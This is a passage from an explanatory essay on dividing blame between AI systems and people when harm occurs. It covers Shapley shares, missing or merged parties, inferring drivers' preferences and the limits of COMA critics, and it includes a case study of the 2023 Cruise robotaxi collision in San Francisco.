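If nobody knows whether the human braked, the cautious rule assigns 0.48 to the AI and 0 to the human. Both minimums come from the case in which the human braked. Triantafyllou and colleagues used a version in their experiments that is easier to compute and even more lenient. It picks the most favourable value for each term in the Shapley formula separately, even if no single policy could produce them all. At the junction, this version assigns 0.44 to the AI because it takes the crash risk from the case in which the human braked, and the risk that would have remained if the AI had braked from the case in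 which the human drove on.

The cautious rule leaves some harm unassigned. If the human did drive on, the avoidable risk was 0.88, and the rule assigns only 0.48 of that. The gap can be just as large when the AI's conduct is certain. Suppose the AI car is known to have blocked the lane to the hospital, but nobody knows whether a second car blocked it too. The AI's share is 1 if it was alone and 0.5 if it wasn't, so the rule assigns it 0.5. The human's lowest possible share is 0, so the rule assigns half of the delay to nobody, even though the AI's car was enough to cause all of it.

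The rule also lets a party reduce its blame by losing evidence. Suppose the human is known to have driven on, and the AI's log, the only record of what the AI did, shows that it drove on too. With the log, the AI's share of the blame is 0.64. If the operator loses the log, the investigator has to allow for the possibility that the AI braked. If it had braked, its share would be 0, so the cautious rule assigns it 0. The human's share also falls, from 0.24 to 0.08.

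Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a method that never blames anyone would be perfectly robust to uncertainty but uninformative, and could do damage by leaving bad behaviour unpenalised. For an AI among bystanders, an investigator could give the benefit of the doubt only to people who had no means of keeping a record. An operator that should have kept a log and can't produce it would get its highest plausible share of the blame, 0.64, while the human would still get 0.08. This breaks Blackstone consistency, since the AI may have braked. But the operator can avoid the risk by keeping the log, an option that a pedestrian or the driver of an old car doesn't have.

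### People missing from the list

An investigator may also overlook a person entirely. Suppose a harm of size 1 required the involvement of three parties, the AI and two people. Each party's Shapley share is ⅓. If the investigator leaves out one person, the calculation treats that person's conduct as a given, and the AI's share rises to ½, or to 1 if both people are left out.

This happens because the efficiency axiom requires the listed parties to bear the whole harm between them. The other axioms hold for the shorter lists too, so checking the axioms would not reveal that anyone was missing.

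Suppose both drivers drove on at the junction, but the investigator lists only the AI. The crash was certain, and the risk would have been 0.2 if the AI had braked, so the AI's share is 0.8 instead of 0.64. Of the human's 0.24 share, 0.16 goes to the AI and 0.08 to the ice.

Leaving a person out can also lower the AI's share of the blame, not just raise it. When the AI and a human both block the hospital lane, each bears 0.5 of the blame. If the investigator's reconstruction includes the human's car but the list of parties omits the human, the lane is blocked with or without the AI, and the AI's share is 0. If the investigator doesn't know about the human's car at all, removing the AI seems to clear the lane, and the AI's share is 1.

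Difference rewards depend less on which parties are listed. In the three-party harm, each party's difference reward is 1 no matter who else is listed, so an operator can't lower its score by naming more people. But the investigator still has to know about everyone whose conduct affected the outcome. An investigator who didn't know about the second car in the hospital lane would give the AI a difference reward of 1 instead of 0.

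Adding people who made no difference (null players) leaves everyone else's Shapley share unchanged. When it is unclear whether someone contributed, the investigator should therefore list them, using a placeholder such as "unknown driver" if necessary. The only drawback is extra computation.

### One party or several?

The investigator also has to decide what counts as one party. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in markets for training data, where a buyer might pay contributors according to their Shapley values. Suppose a model needs data from both A and B, so each gets half the payment. If A then splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs both parts, there seem to be three necessary contributors. Each gets ⅓, so A collects ⅔. In general, if a result needs n parties and one of them appears under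 k names, that party's share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1).

Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no payment rule can always give the reported identities their exact Shapley values and also ensure that nobody gains by using false names. This is true even when every coalition's value is either 0 or 1 and adding members never lowers it.

Blame reverses the incentive, so parties can gain by passing as one. Suppose a crash required one mistake by the company that built an AI car, another by the company that operated it, and a third by a human driver. If the two companies appear as a single entry, their joint share of the blame falls from ⅔ to ½ and the driver's rises from ⅓ to ½, although nobody did anything differently. This example proves the corresponding result for blame, that no method can both give the reported parties exact Shapley shares and guarantee that nobody gains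 by merging.

Merging parties can also raise their combined share of the blame. In the example where the AI vehicle blocked the road, suppose the two drivers coordinate whenever both are outsiders. Listed separately, they bear 0.67 each, or 1.33 together. Listed as one party, they bear 2, and the AI's share falls from 4.67 to 4. The pair was essential to the harm, though neither driver was essential alone. A haulage firm that employed both drivers would want the investigator to list them separately.

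For data markets, Burnat and Davidson propose grouping contributions that appear to belong together and calculating values for the groups. Contributions could be grouped because they have matching files, similar content or linked accounts. In tests on synthetic data, contributors who submitted copies and near-copies under false names earned 1.74 times the honest payment with ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times with grouping. If a contributor divides data into parts that have nothing in common, comparing the parts doesn't help, and the buyer needs other evidence, such as identity checks.

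Grouping would stop a firm from reducing its blame by posing as several parties. It wouldn't reveal two companies recorded as one, because there is no second entry to compare. The investigator would have to check contracts and internal records to find out who made which decisions, and should choose a rule for what counts as a party before calculating any shares.

Another option is the Banzhaf index, which averages a party's marginal contributions equally over all coalitions of the other parties. When a harm needs three parties, each one makes a difference only if both others are present. That is true in one of the four coalitions the others can form, so each party gets ¼. If two of them merge, they get ½ together, the same as before. Burnat and Davidson show that in this kind of case, splitting one party into two brings no gain, and splitting it into more lowers its total.

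The drawback is that the scores needn't add up to the harm. Here they add up to ¾, and in one of the graph tasks that Triantafyllou and colleagues tested, the index assigned more total blame than there was inefficiency. The index also doesn't solve the problem of missing people. If one of the three necessary parties is left off the list, the AI's score doubles from ¼ to ½.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

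A collision involving a Cruise robotaxi on 2 October 2023 shows how much these choices can matter. The most detailed account is in a filing that Cruise (2024), a General Motors subsidiary, made to the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel represented Cruise and General Motors, and Exponent worked for Cruise using data that Cruise supplied.

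At about 9:29 p.m. a woman entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 miles per hour, and stopped briefly. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to pull over after a side collision instead of staying put. It therefore drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software could have moved the car as far as 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning on her leg, which the system registered as a faulty sensor.

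The police cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and concluded that the driver was "most at fault". The driver had fled, according to a police statement reported in *Woman hospitalized after a car hits her* (Los Angeles Times, 2023). It remains unclear whether the police ever identified the driver. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office still mentioned only a "human-driven vehicle" in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

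The robotaxi's cameras and sensors recorded the Nissan's speed, its swerves and the moment its brake lights came on. An investigator can therefore include the driver in the calculation even though the driver's identity is unknown.

Consider only the additional harm from the dragging, and call it d. The dragging would not have happened if the woman had waited for the signal, if the Nissan had stopped for her, or if the robotaxi had stayed where it first came to rest. All three were necessary, so the Shapley shares depend on the list as follows:

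| Who and what the account includes | Robotaxi | Nissan driver | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three parties | d/3 | d/3 | d/3 |
| no Nissan driver | d/2 | – | d/2 |
| robotaxi only | d | – | – |
| all three parties, but no dragging | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the three equal shares in the first row are hard to accept as a judgment of fault. They are equal because each party was necessary for the harm. But someone who crosses against a signal takes the risk of being hit, and could hardly expect a car that had already stopped to drive off with them underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

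The robotaxi's part in the initial impact is less certain. Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting the woman, the car needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which is about when she landed in its lane. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before the impact. Exponent wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. It also listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor, and said that slightly earlier braking might have made the impact less severe. Cruise went further when it announced the findings, stating that its car "unavoidably struck her".

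If the robotaxi could not have prevented or softened the impact, it was a null player in that part of the harm and its share is 0. Otherwise its share is positive. The cautious rule would resolve this uncertainty in the robotaxi's favour, based on an analysis its operator had paid for.

Within hours of the collision, public accounts had left out one of the parties and one of the actions. The San Francisco Fire Department's first news release did not mention the Nissan, and early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone. Cruise's managers then focused on correcting those stories. According to Cruise's filing, the video the company showed journalists ended just before the robotaxi hit the woman, and its statements to the media did not mention the dragging.

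By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's representatives tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators and city officials, but they didn't point out the dragging. Connection problems probably kept several officials from seeing it clearly. In a later meeting without such problems, city transport, police and fire officials watched the video several times, noticed that the car had moved again, and asked about it.

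Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety regulator, one day and ten days after the collision, also omitted the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

A calculation based on the fire department's release would have assigned the robotaxi at least half of d, while one based on Cruise's written reports would have assigned it none, because the reports gave no sign that this harm had occurred. Cruise, the company being assessed, would have received the benefit of the doubt even though it held the most complete recording and was best able to establish what happened.

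The robotaxi's share also depends on how many companies supplied its technology. Exponent found that a map error contributed to the dragging. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which was its software's target, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Suppose a separate supplier had provided the map, and both this error and the misread impact were necessary. The number of necessary parties would then be four, and the two companies behind the robotaxi would together bear half of d instead of a third.

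Nobody can collect the share assigned to a driver who can't be found. If the woman could recover only the robotaxi's third, she would bear the missing driver's third as well as her own. If she and Cruise split the missing third equally, Cruise would pay d/2, the same amount as if the driver had not been on the list. That may be a fair rule for compensation, but an investigator who adopts it should still record that a third party was involved.

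Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. The sum doesn't show how either side divided the blame, because companies also settle to avoid a trial.

An engineer can decide what to change in the car without dividing the harm. The car would have prevented all of d by staying put, whoever else was to blame. Cruise recalled 950 of its automated driving systems and developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the impact.

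## Blame when people's preferences are unknown

Suppose the AI and the human both drove on at the junction and crashed, and cameras and both cars' logs give the investigator a complete record of their actions. If the calculation assumes that absent people follow their own interests, the shares of blame still depend on how much of a hurry the human was in, which no camera records.

### One crash, three sets of shares

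As before, an absent AI brakes, an absent human sees what the AI does and follows self-interest, and the human loses 10 in a crash. The human's expected loss from driving on is 0.8 if the AI brakes and 4 if it doesn't. An absent human drives on only if the time saved is worth more than that loss.

| Value of saved time | What an absent human does | v(∅) | v({AI}) | AI's share | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
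| 0.5 | always brakes | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 2 | brakes only if the AI drives on | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | never brakes | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

The other two values are the same in every row: v({human}) is 0.2 and v({AI, human}) is 1.

In the last row, the human drives on when "present" because that is what happened, and drives on when "absent" because nothing would have made them brake. Their share is ½ × (0.2 − 0.2) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. The AI raises the expected harm from 0.2 to 1 whether it joins first or second, so its share is 0.80. The null-player axiom requires a zero share for anyone whose presence never changes the expected harm, so a driver too reckless ever to brake gets no blame.

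The human's share of the blame depends only on the ratio between how much the driver values saved time and how much they mind a crash. It falls to zero once that ratio exceeds 0.4. A driver who is in no hurry but hardly minds crashing gets the same exemption as one who is desperate to get somewhere.

This gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A driver who values saved time at 2 can cut their share from 0.20 to 0 by claiming to value it at 5, which moves the whole 0.20 to the AI. The AI's operator would prefer the investigator to accept the preferences in the middle row, where the AI's share is lowest. Saying "I was in a hurry" would almost be a confession in an ordinary dispute about fault, but here it clears the driver of all blame.

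### Haste, misjudgement or not seeing the AI

Inferring the human's preference from the crash gives a share of 0 to anyone who drove on in these circumstances. If the human saw the AI driving on, judged the risk correctly and did what was best for themselves, the saved time must have been worth more than 4 to them, and at that value their share is 0. The first two rows assign the human some blame only because driving on was against the human's own interests. The self-interest convention therefore assigns blame for mistakes but not for deliberate recklessness.

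To apply it, an investigator has to separate what the driver wanted from what the driver got wrong. Three quite different drivers could have produced the same recording:

| Why the human drove on | Value of saved time | AI's share | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| was in a great hurry and accepted the risk | 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| thought driving on added 0.1 to the risk, not 0.4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
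| did not see the AI | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The driver who failed to see the other car bears the most blame, and the one who knowingly took the risk bears none. These shares are calculated as if an absent driver had accurate information. If absent drivers keep their mistaken beliefs, all three would drive on regardless of what the AI did, so all three shares are 0.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any reward function, some planner yields the observed behaviour, such as one that produces it whatever the reward is.

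Collecting more data doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. Such an observer could predict the driver perfectly and still not know which of the driver's actions were mistakes.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit. One is that the driver wants nothing and just follows a rule that happens to match everything they do. Another is that the driver's only desire is to do exactly what they do. A third is that the driver wants the opposite and always picks the worst option.

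They also argue that a sensible explanation would be more complicated than these, because it must specify every human bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove this part of their case. A sensible explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour.

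A separate result doesn't depend on that step. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does a mirror image in which the person wants the reverse of R and plans in reverse, and the two explanations are about equally simple. For the driver who values saved time at 2 and misjudged the ice, the mirror image is a driver who wants to crash, dislikes saving time and is bad at getting what they want. This driver's interests would really have been served by braking when the AI brakes and driving on when it drives on. Judged by those interests, the AI's share of the blame rises from 0.60 to 0.84 and the human's falls from 0.20 to 0.04.

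Nobody would believe the mirror image, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a reason a normative assumption. They suggest that people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, describes a simple one for software, which is to search the program for a part that scores outcomes and a part that uses those scores to choose actions. This could work for some AI systems, but the same search of a human brain would find nothing. An investigator may therefore be able to read the AI's objective from its code but have to guess the driver's.

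### Learning preferences from many encounters

Recent research on games with several players makes progress by assuming that players choose in a particular way, but even then, one pattern of behaviour reveals little about their preferences. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of two hunters who can each hunt stag or hare. If both rationally hunt stag, an observer learns that neither would gain by switching alone. Otherwise, the payoffs could be anything. Similarly, a record of both cars driving on at the junction doesn't show what the human would want to do if the AI braked, which is needed for v(∅).

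Many researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. Suppose the human can't see what the AI is doing but knows that it brakes with probability q. A common version of the assumption is

P(human drives on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηg)),

where g is the human's average gain from driving on and η measures how strongly gains affect choices. If saved time is worth t and a crash costs C, then g = t − C(0.4 − 0.32q). Freihaut and Ramponi show that noisy choices reveal only averages of this kind, taken over the other player's actions.

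Suppose two drivers each meet an AI that brakes half the time, with η equal to 1. The first values saved time at 3.4 and loses 10 in a crash, while the second values it at 2.2 and loses 5. Both have an average gain of 1, so both drive on 73% of the time, and they could not be distinguished with any amount of data from these encounters. But if they could see the AI driving on, only the first would brake. If both cars drove on and crashed, the first driver's share of the blame would be 0.20 and the second's would be 0.

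The drivers can be told apart if the AI changes its behaviour. If it always brakes, the first drives on 93% of the time and the second 86%. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that in some games, watching someone respond to one fixed policy can never reveal enough to choose a good policy, even with unlimited data. The paper's method varies the policy to make the responses as informative as possible. The loss from acting on the inferred preferences then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, so four times as many observations halve it. No method can improve on this rate by much. In simulations of rangers and poachers, the method did about as well as, or better than, every alternative.

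The method assumes two players, the second of whom knows the first's policy and responds to it noisily, with a known η. Their preferences must also be a weighted sum of known features. Even if drivers met these conditions, an AI car would have to drive on at some icy junctions to see how people reacted. A simulator is safer, and the virtual-reality study by Broaddus and colleagues varied how the automated car behaved. But people may take more risks in a simulator because they can't be hurt.

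If η is also unknown, a careful person with little at stake can look just like an erratic person with a lot at stake, as Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*. Doubling t and C while halving η leaves every choice unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect the shares at the junction, which depend only on the ratio of t to C, but it would matter to someone trying to measure how much a crash harmed the driver.

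Virk and colleagues study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also studies these games and gives the exact condition under which noisy behaviour determines the payoffs. With two actions per player, behaviour supplies only two equations, so it can determine at most two unknowns. A crash that hurts both drivers is not zero-sum. *MA-UITD* (2026), which presents a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, notes that other kinds of game need extra assumptions. It assumes that each agent's reward depends on the state the agent reaches.

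The assumption of noisy rationality can also be wrong in a way that makes an investigator more confident in the wrong answer as data accumulates. The driver who misjudged the ice treated the added risk as a quarter of its true size. If that driver always does this, they behave like someone who judges ice correctly but loses only 2.5 in a crash. An investigator would conclude that the driver values the saved time at 0.8 of a crash, well above the 0.4 threshold, and assign a share of 0 instead of 0.20.

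### Reporting a range

One response is to calculate the shares for every preference that fits the evidence and report them all. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the full set of payoffs that could explain two players' behaviour. The set is always large. For example, payoffs of zero for every outcome fit any behaviour, because a player who doesn't care about the outcome has no reason to act differently.

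Even estimating the set of possible preferences can be impossible if the players are perfectly rational. If a driver never brakes, driving on must be at least as good for them as braking. But a driver who brakes once in a million encounters must find the two exactly equal, because a perfectly rational player never chooses the worse option. The two drivers' sets of possible preferences are very different, but no record of realistic length could distinguish the drivers.

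Barbara and colleagues solve this by assuming either that players use each of their chosen actions with some minimum frequency or that their choices can fall short of the best by up to a tolerance, α. Under the second assumption, the number of observations needed is roughly proportional to 1/(ε²α), where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as many observations and halving the tolerance requires about twice as many.

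Even without such data, we can bound the shares of blame at the junction, because an absent human can respond to the AI in only four ways: always brake, never brake, do the same as the AI, or do the opposite. In that order, the AI's shares are 0.64, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.60, and the human's are 0.24, 0, 0.04 and 0.20. So whatever the human wanted, the AI's share is at least 0.60 and more than twice the human's.

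The human's share is much less certain. Any single estimate will be wrong by at least 0.12 for some preferences. An investigator can narrow the range by assuming more about how the human makes decisions, but those assumptions may determine the answer. For instance, the range shrinks to 0 if the investigator assumes that the human saw the AI and was perfectly rational.

An AI that must act without knowing people's preferences faces a similar problem. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let it use either the average over the possibilities or the worst case. Suppose the robot gains 5 by blocking the corridor, and person A loses 2 with probability 0.99 or 20 with probability 0.01. If the robot uses the average, the loss is 2.18, so it blocks the corridor. If it uses the worst case, the loss is 20, so it stays out, and it would do so even if that loss had a probability of one in a billion.

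### Judging people by a standard

An investigator could instead ignore what this driver wanted and ask what a reasonable driver would have done. If a reasonable driver brakes on ice, the human's share is 0.24 in all three versions of the story, as it is under Mu and Najib's rule. The driver can no longer lower that share by claiming to be in a hurry or by being reckless.

The shares depend on the standard, though, and someone has to set it. If the standard allows a reasonable driver to value saved time at 2, the human's share is 0.20. As with any safe baseline, the calculation also no longer predicts what this particular driver would have done.

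Empathic Q-learning puts the AI in the other agent's place and judges that agent's situation by the AI's own values. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) tested it on a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat, where either could injure the other in a collision. The less weight the robot gave to its own interests, the fewer cats it harmed, although it took longer to learn to survive.

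The approach worked because injury was bad for both. For the same reason, a standard value for the harm of a crash is easier to defend at the junction than one for saved time. A driver taking a badly injured passenger to hospital may have good reason to value a few minutes at 5, so a fair standard would need an exception for such cases. Applying it would again raise the question of what the driver wanted, but an investigator could check the answer against hospital records.

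### Asking people

After a crash, a driver's answer about whether they were in a hurry is unreliable. An investigator could ask beforehand, using a standard method from experimental economics that gives the driver a financial reason to answer honestly. The driver names the smallest payment they would accept to wait at the junction. The investigator then draws a price at random between 0 and 10. If the price is at least as high as the driver's answer, the driver waits and receives that price. Otherwise, the driver goes ahead and receives nothing.

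The driver does best by answering truthfully. A driver who values the time at 2 but answers 5 would turn down a payment of 3 and miss a gain of 1. If they answered 1, they might have to wait in exchange for a payment of 1.5 and lose 0.5.

This changes if the driver knows the answer will also be used to assign blame. An answer just above 4 would reduce the driver's share from 0.20 to 0. If all prices are equally likely, exaggerating this way costs the driver 0.2 on average. If the penalty is 10 per unit of blame, the lie saves the driver 2 in every crash where neither car brakes. Lying is therefore worthwhile for a driver who expects more than 0.1 such crashes while the answer remains in force. Few drivers expect that many, but a larger penalty or an answer that stays on file for years would make lying more attractive.

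The device also measures only how much people value their time on the day they are asked, and they are more rushed on some days than others. It can't measure the cost of a crash, because nobody can offer a driver a real crash at a random price. The investigator also usually can't ask bystanders in advance, because nobody knows who they will be.

Asking a sample of other drivers avoids the incentive to lie, since their answers don't affect their own blame. If half the drivers who crash in this way value saved time at 0.5, 40% at 2 and 10% at 5, the average shares are 0.64 for the AI and 0.20 for the human. The proportions must describe the drivers who crash, not everyone who uses the junction, because drivers in a hurry are more likely to drive on and so crash more often.

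## Why a central critic cannot be trained on bystanders

Even if an investigator knew what everyone wanted, a COMA calculation would still need a harm figure for combinations of actions that never occurred. So far, the four crash risks at the junction have been given, but COMA gets such figures from its central critic, which has to learn them from experience. Bystanders provide much less of the right experience than simulated teammates do.

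### How COMA's critic learns

In the StarCraft experiments, Foerster and colleagues gave the critic information that included the type and position of every unit on the map and the local view of the agent it was assessing. The critic learned on-policy, meaning it used only battles fought under the agents' current policies. Whenever the policies changed, new battles provided new data.

The designers also made the agents explore by keeping the probability of every action at or above ε/|U|, where |U| is the number of actions and ε fell from 0.5 to 0.02 over 750 battles. If two drivers at the junction followed this rule, each driver would take each of the two actions at least 25% of the time at first and at least 1% of the time later. Both would drive on in at least one encounter in 16 at the start and one in 10,000 by the end, so the critic would eventually be trained on all four combinations.

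Nobody can tell a human driver to ignore an oncoming car one time in four, or repeat the encounter. Foerster and colleagues couldn't return to a chosen moment in StarCraft either, but they could start as many new battles as they liked, and they trained each method 35 separate times on each map. An investigator usually has one crash and any records the AI's operator kept of similar encounters.

People can also change their behaviour faster than the critic learns. The proof that COMA's learning converges assumes that the policies change sufficiently slowly compared with the critic. In the earlier example, the driver who relies on the AI car's reputation switches from braking to driving on when the AI's braking rate rises from 60% to 65%. A critic trained at 60% has data only from cases where the human brakes. For an AI that brakes 65% of the time, it would predict a risk of 0.65 × 0.12 + 0.35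 × 0.6 = 0.288, but the true risk is 0.48.

Even the critic's input is hard to obtain. Amato considers it a mistake to give COMA's critic only the current state, and writes the formula with each agent's history of actions and observations instead. Designers can log those histories for software agents, but for a human driver they would need a record of what the driver had noticed.

### The case missing from the log

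Suppose an AI car has passed through the junction thousands of times, sometimes braking and sometimes driving on. The human drivers always see what it is doing and do the opposite, so the log contains only two of the four combinations of actions. To credit the AI for braking while a human drove on, COMA needs an estimate of the risk if both had driven on, but the log contains no such case.

| AI car | Human driver | In the log? | Critic A's risk | Critic B's risk |
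|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | brakes | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| brakes | drives on | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| drives on | drives on | no | 0 | 1 |

Both critics fit the log perfectly, and so would a critic with any value from 0 to 1 in the last row. With the human's action held fixed, critic A implies that the AI's braking raised the risk of harm by 0.2 (0.2 − 0 = 0.2), while critic B implies that it lowered the risk by 0.8 (0.2 − 1 = −0.8).

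These figures are difference rewards with "drive on" as the default action. COMA's advantage is the difference reward multiplied by the probability that the AI drives on, so an AI that brakes half the time could get anything from 0.1 to −0.4. A longer log wouldn't narrow this range, because the drivers' reaction to the AI keeps the missing case out of the log.

A trained network would still produce a single number, determined by its design. If the critic were given the risk when both brake, 0.12, and were designed to add the two drivers' contributions, it would estimate the missing risk as 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.68. The true figure is 1, so it would miss the joint risk of 0.32.

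The log also doesn't contain the case where both the human and the AI brake. Without it, an investigator can't confirm that the human added 0.08 of risk by driving on when the AI braked. Based on the log alone, the human could have added as much as 0.2 of risk or prevented as much as 0.8.

We can still calculate the total effect of the AI's braking, including the human's reaction, from the log as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. This holds if the AI's choice to brake was unrelated to other causes of crashes. If it braked mostly on the iciest days, the comparison would make braking look more dangerous than it is.

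Making the AI brake at random would deal with the ice but would not supply the missing case, because the humans would still brake whenever the AI drove on. Hiding the AI's choice until the human had no time to react would supply that case, but it would cause real crashes. At this junction, an engineer can more safely test each car alone on ice and find that the AI's car fails to stop 20% of the time and the human's 60%. If the skids are independent, these figures give all four risks. This works because a crash here depends only on whether the cars stop. It wouldn't work if the drivers might also swerve at the last moment, or if the harm were a patient's death.

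Real experiments have the same gap. In their virtual-reality study, Broaddus and colleagues recorded ten trials in which a human crossed ahead of the car that never yielded. These were spread over four traffic scenarios, with at most three in any one, and they left them out because they judged them too few to model. The drivers in these trials may also be unusual. They may have arrived earlier than most, so what happened to them is weak evidence of what would have happened to the others.

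### What experiments cannot settle

An experiment could fill an empty row of the table, at least in a simulator, but some of the measures from the section on people's reactions are harder to estimate. The human-specific effect combines the AI's behaviour from one version of events with the human's behaviour from another, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that such agent-specific effects are generally not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if every causal model that has the same structure and fits the data gives it the same value. Their result applies when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, even if the data include experiments.

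Suppose the AI can brake early or late, and its car skids in half of all encounters either way. The human brakes after seeing a skid and otherwise drives on. A skid leads to a crash exactly when the human doesn't brake. What would happen if the AI braked early but the human acted as they would have after late braking?

The same icy patches may cause a skid whether the AI brakes early or late. The human then brakes exactly when necessary, and nobody crashes. Alternatively, early braking may cause skids only in the encounters where late braking would not. The human then brakes only at the wrong times, and half the encounters end in a crash. The human-specific effect is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

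No experiment can distinguish these possibilities. Even an experimenter who controlled both drivers would see skids in half the encounters with early braking and half of those with late braking. To learn more, they would have to run the same encounter twice under identical conditions.

Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by assuming noise monotonicity. In their models, each event depends on its causes and on a chance number that stands for everything the model leaves out. Noise monotonicity means that each event's possible values can be ordered so that, for any fixed causes, a higher chance number never produces a lower value. In the skid example, the chance number could be how slippery the road is. A road slippery enough for a skid after early braking is then also slippery enough for one after late braking, so the human-specific effect is 0.

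This assumption provably makes the effects identifiable. It is also provable that, for any observed pattern of behaviour and any choice of orders, some noise-monotonic model fits. An investigator can therefore always apply the method, but the recorded behaviour can never show that the assumption is false or that the chosen order is wrong. "No skid, then skid" is a natural order, but it is less clear how to rank a driver's options of braking, swerving and sounding the horn.

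The researchers tested how much this matters in a simulated task whose true causal model was known. Six agents crossed a graph from left to right, moving up, down or straight ahead at each step, and succeeded if two of them finished at each of the three end points. The agents moved at random between 5% and 30% of the time. From 500 failed runs, the researchers selected 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.75, and estimated the effects that passed through every possible group of other agents.

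The estimates remained reasonably accurate when the assumed rates of random movement were wrong by up to 5 percentage points, especially where the true effect was small. Assuming the wrong order for the three moves could make the estimates much less accurate. Reversing the right order reduced accuracy relatively little, which makes sense because an order and its reverse match up the same outcomes. The six possible orders therefore amount to only three different assumptions, but an investigator without the true model cannot check which is right.

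Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up on dividing effects that such assumptions often fail in practice, and they suggest calculating bounds instead of single estimates. For the skid example, that would mean reporting a range from 0 to 0.5.

### Ten people at once

The gaps grow quickly with the number of people. Ten people with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, not counting the AI's own. They form only 1,024 coalitions, but valuing each one still requires predicting what those outside it would do.

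A critic doesn't have to see every combination, since a neural network can generalise from similar ones. COMA's network also takes the other agents' actions as inputs, so it doesn't need a separate output for each joint action. Foerster and colleagues found that the difficulty of exploring with many agents at once, rather than the size of the critic, limited how many agents they could train.

In ordinary life, people try even fewer combinations of actions. Suppose each of the ten people takes their usual action 90% of the time and each of four other actions 2.5% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that three particular people each take one particular unusual action while the other seven act as usual is 0.025³ × 0.9⁷, or about once in 134,000 encounters. Serious accidents often involve several unusual actions at once, so the critic would have the least data on the cases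 where an investigator needs it most.

### Replaying and simulating drivers

The simplest substitute for real bystanders is a recording. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a self-driving policy among cars that follow their recorded paths whatever the AI does. The paper acknowledges that real drivers would react, but uses recordings so that the original driver's path remains a consistent guide for training. A critic trained this way would learn how the AI's actions affect people who never respond to it.

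In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 scenarios from real driving data, giving the automated car new paths chosen to force other drivers to react. When the other cars repeated their recorded movements instead, at least one hit the automated car in 83% of scenarios. Because the researchers selected scenarios with a conflict, this figure doesn't estimate how often reactions matter on ordinary roads.

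The next test replaced the recordings with six models that simulate drivers. Three of these reproduced real traffic closely when they controlled every car, including the automated one, which had about 0.01 collisions per scenario. When the automated car took its new path, that figure rose to about 0.14. Some of the increase reflects harder scenarios, but models that fit the recorded traffic better did not reliably react better. One model matched the recordings more closely than the model it was based on, yet had slightly more collisions.

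Even a score of zero would not show that a model reacts as people do. The benchmark checks whether simulated drivers avoid collisions, stay on the road and move in physically possible ways. It can't compare their reactions to the new path with those of the real drivers, who never saw it. A model of perfectly careful drivers would do well but would make a reckless AI look safe.

*ReactDrive* (2026), which generates video of traffic reacting to a car, has the same limitation. It could measure errors in the other cars' movements only when the car followed its real path. For other paths, it relied on people's preferences between videos, which measure how plausible a reaction looks.

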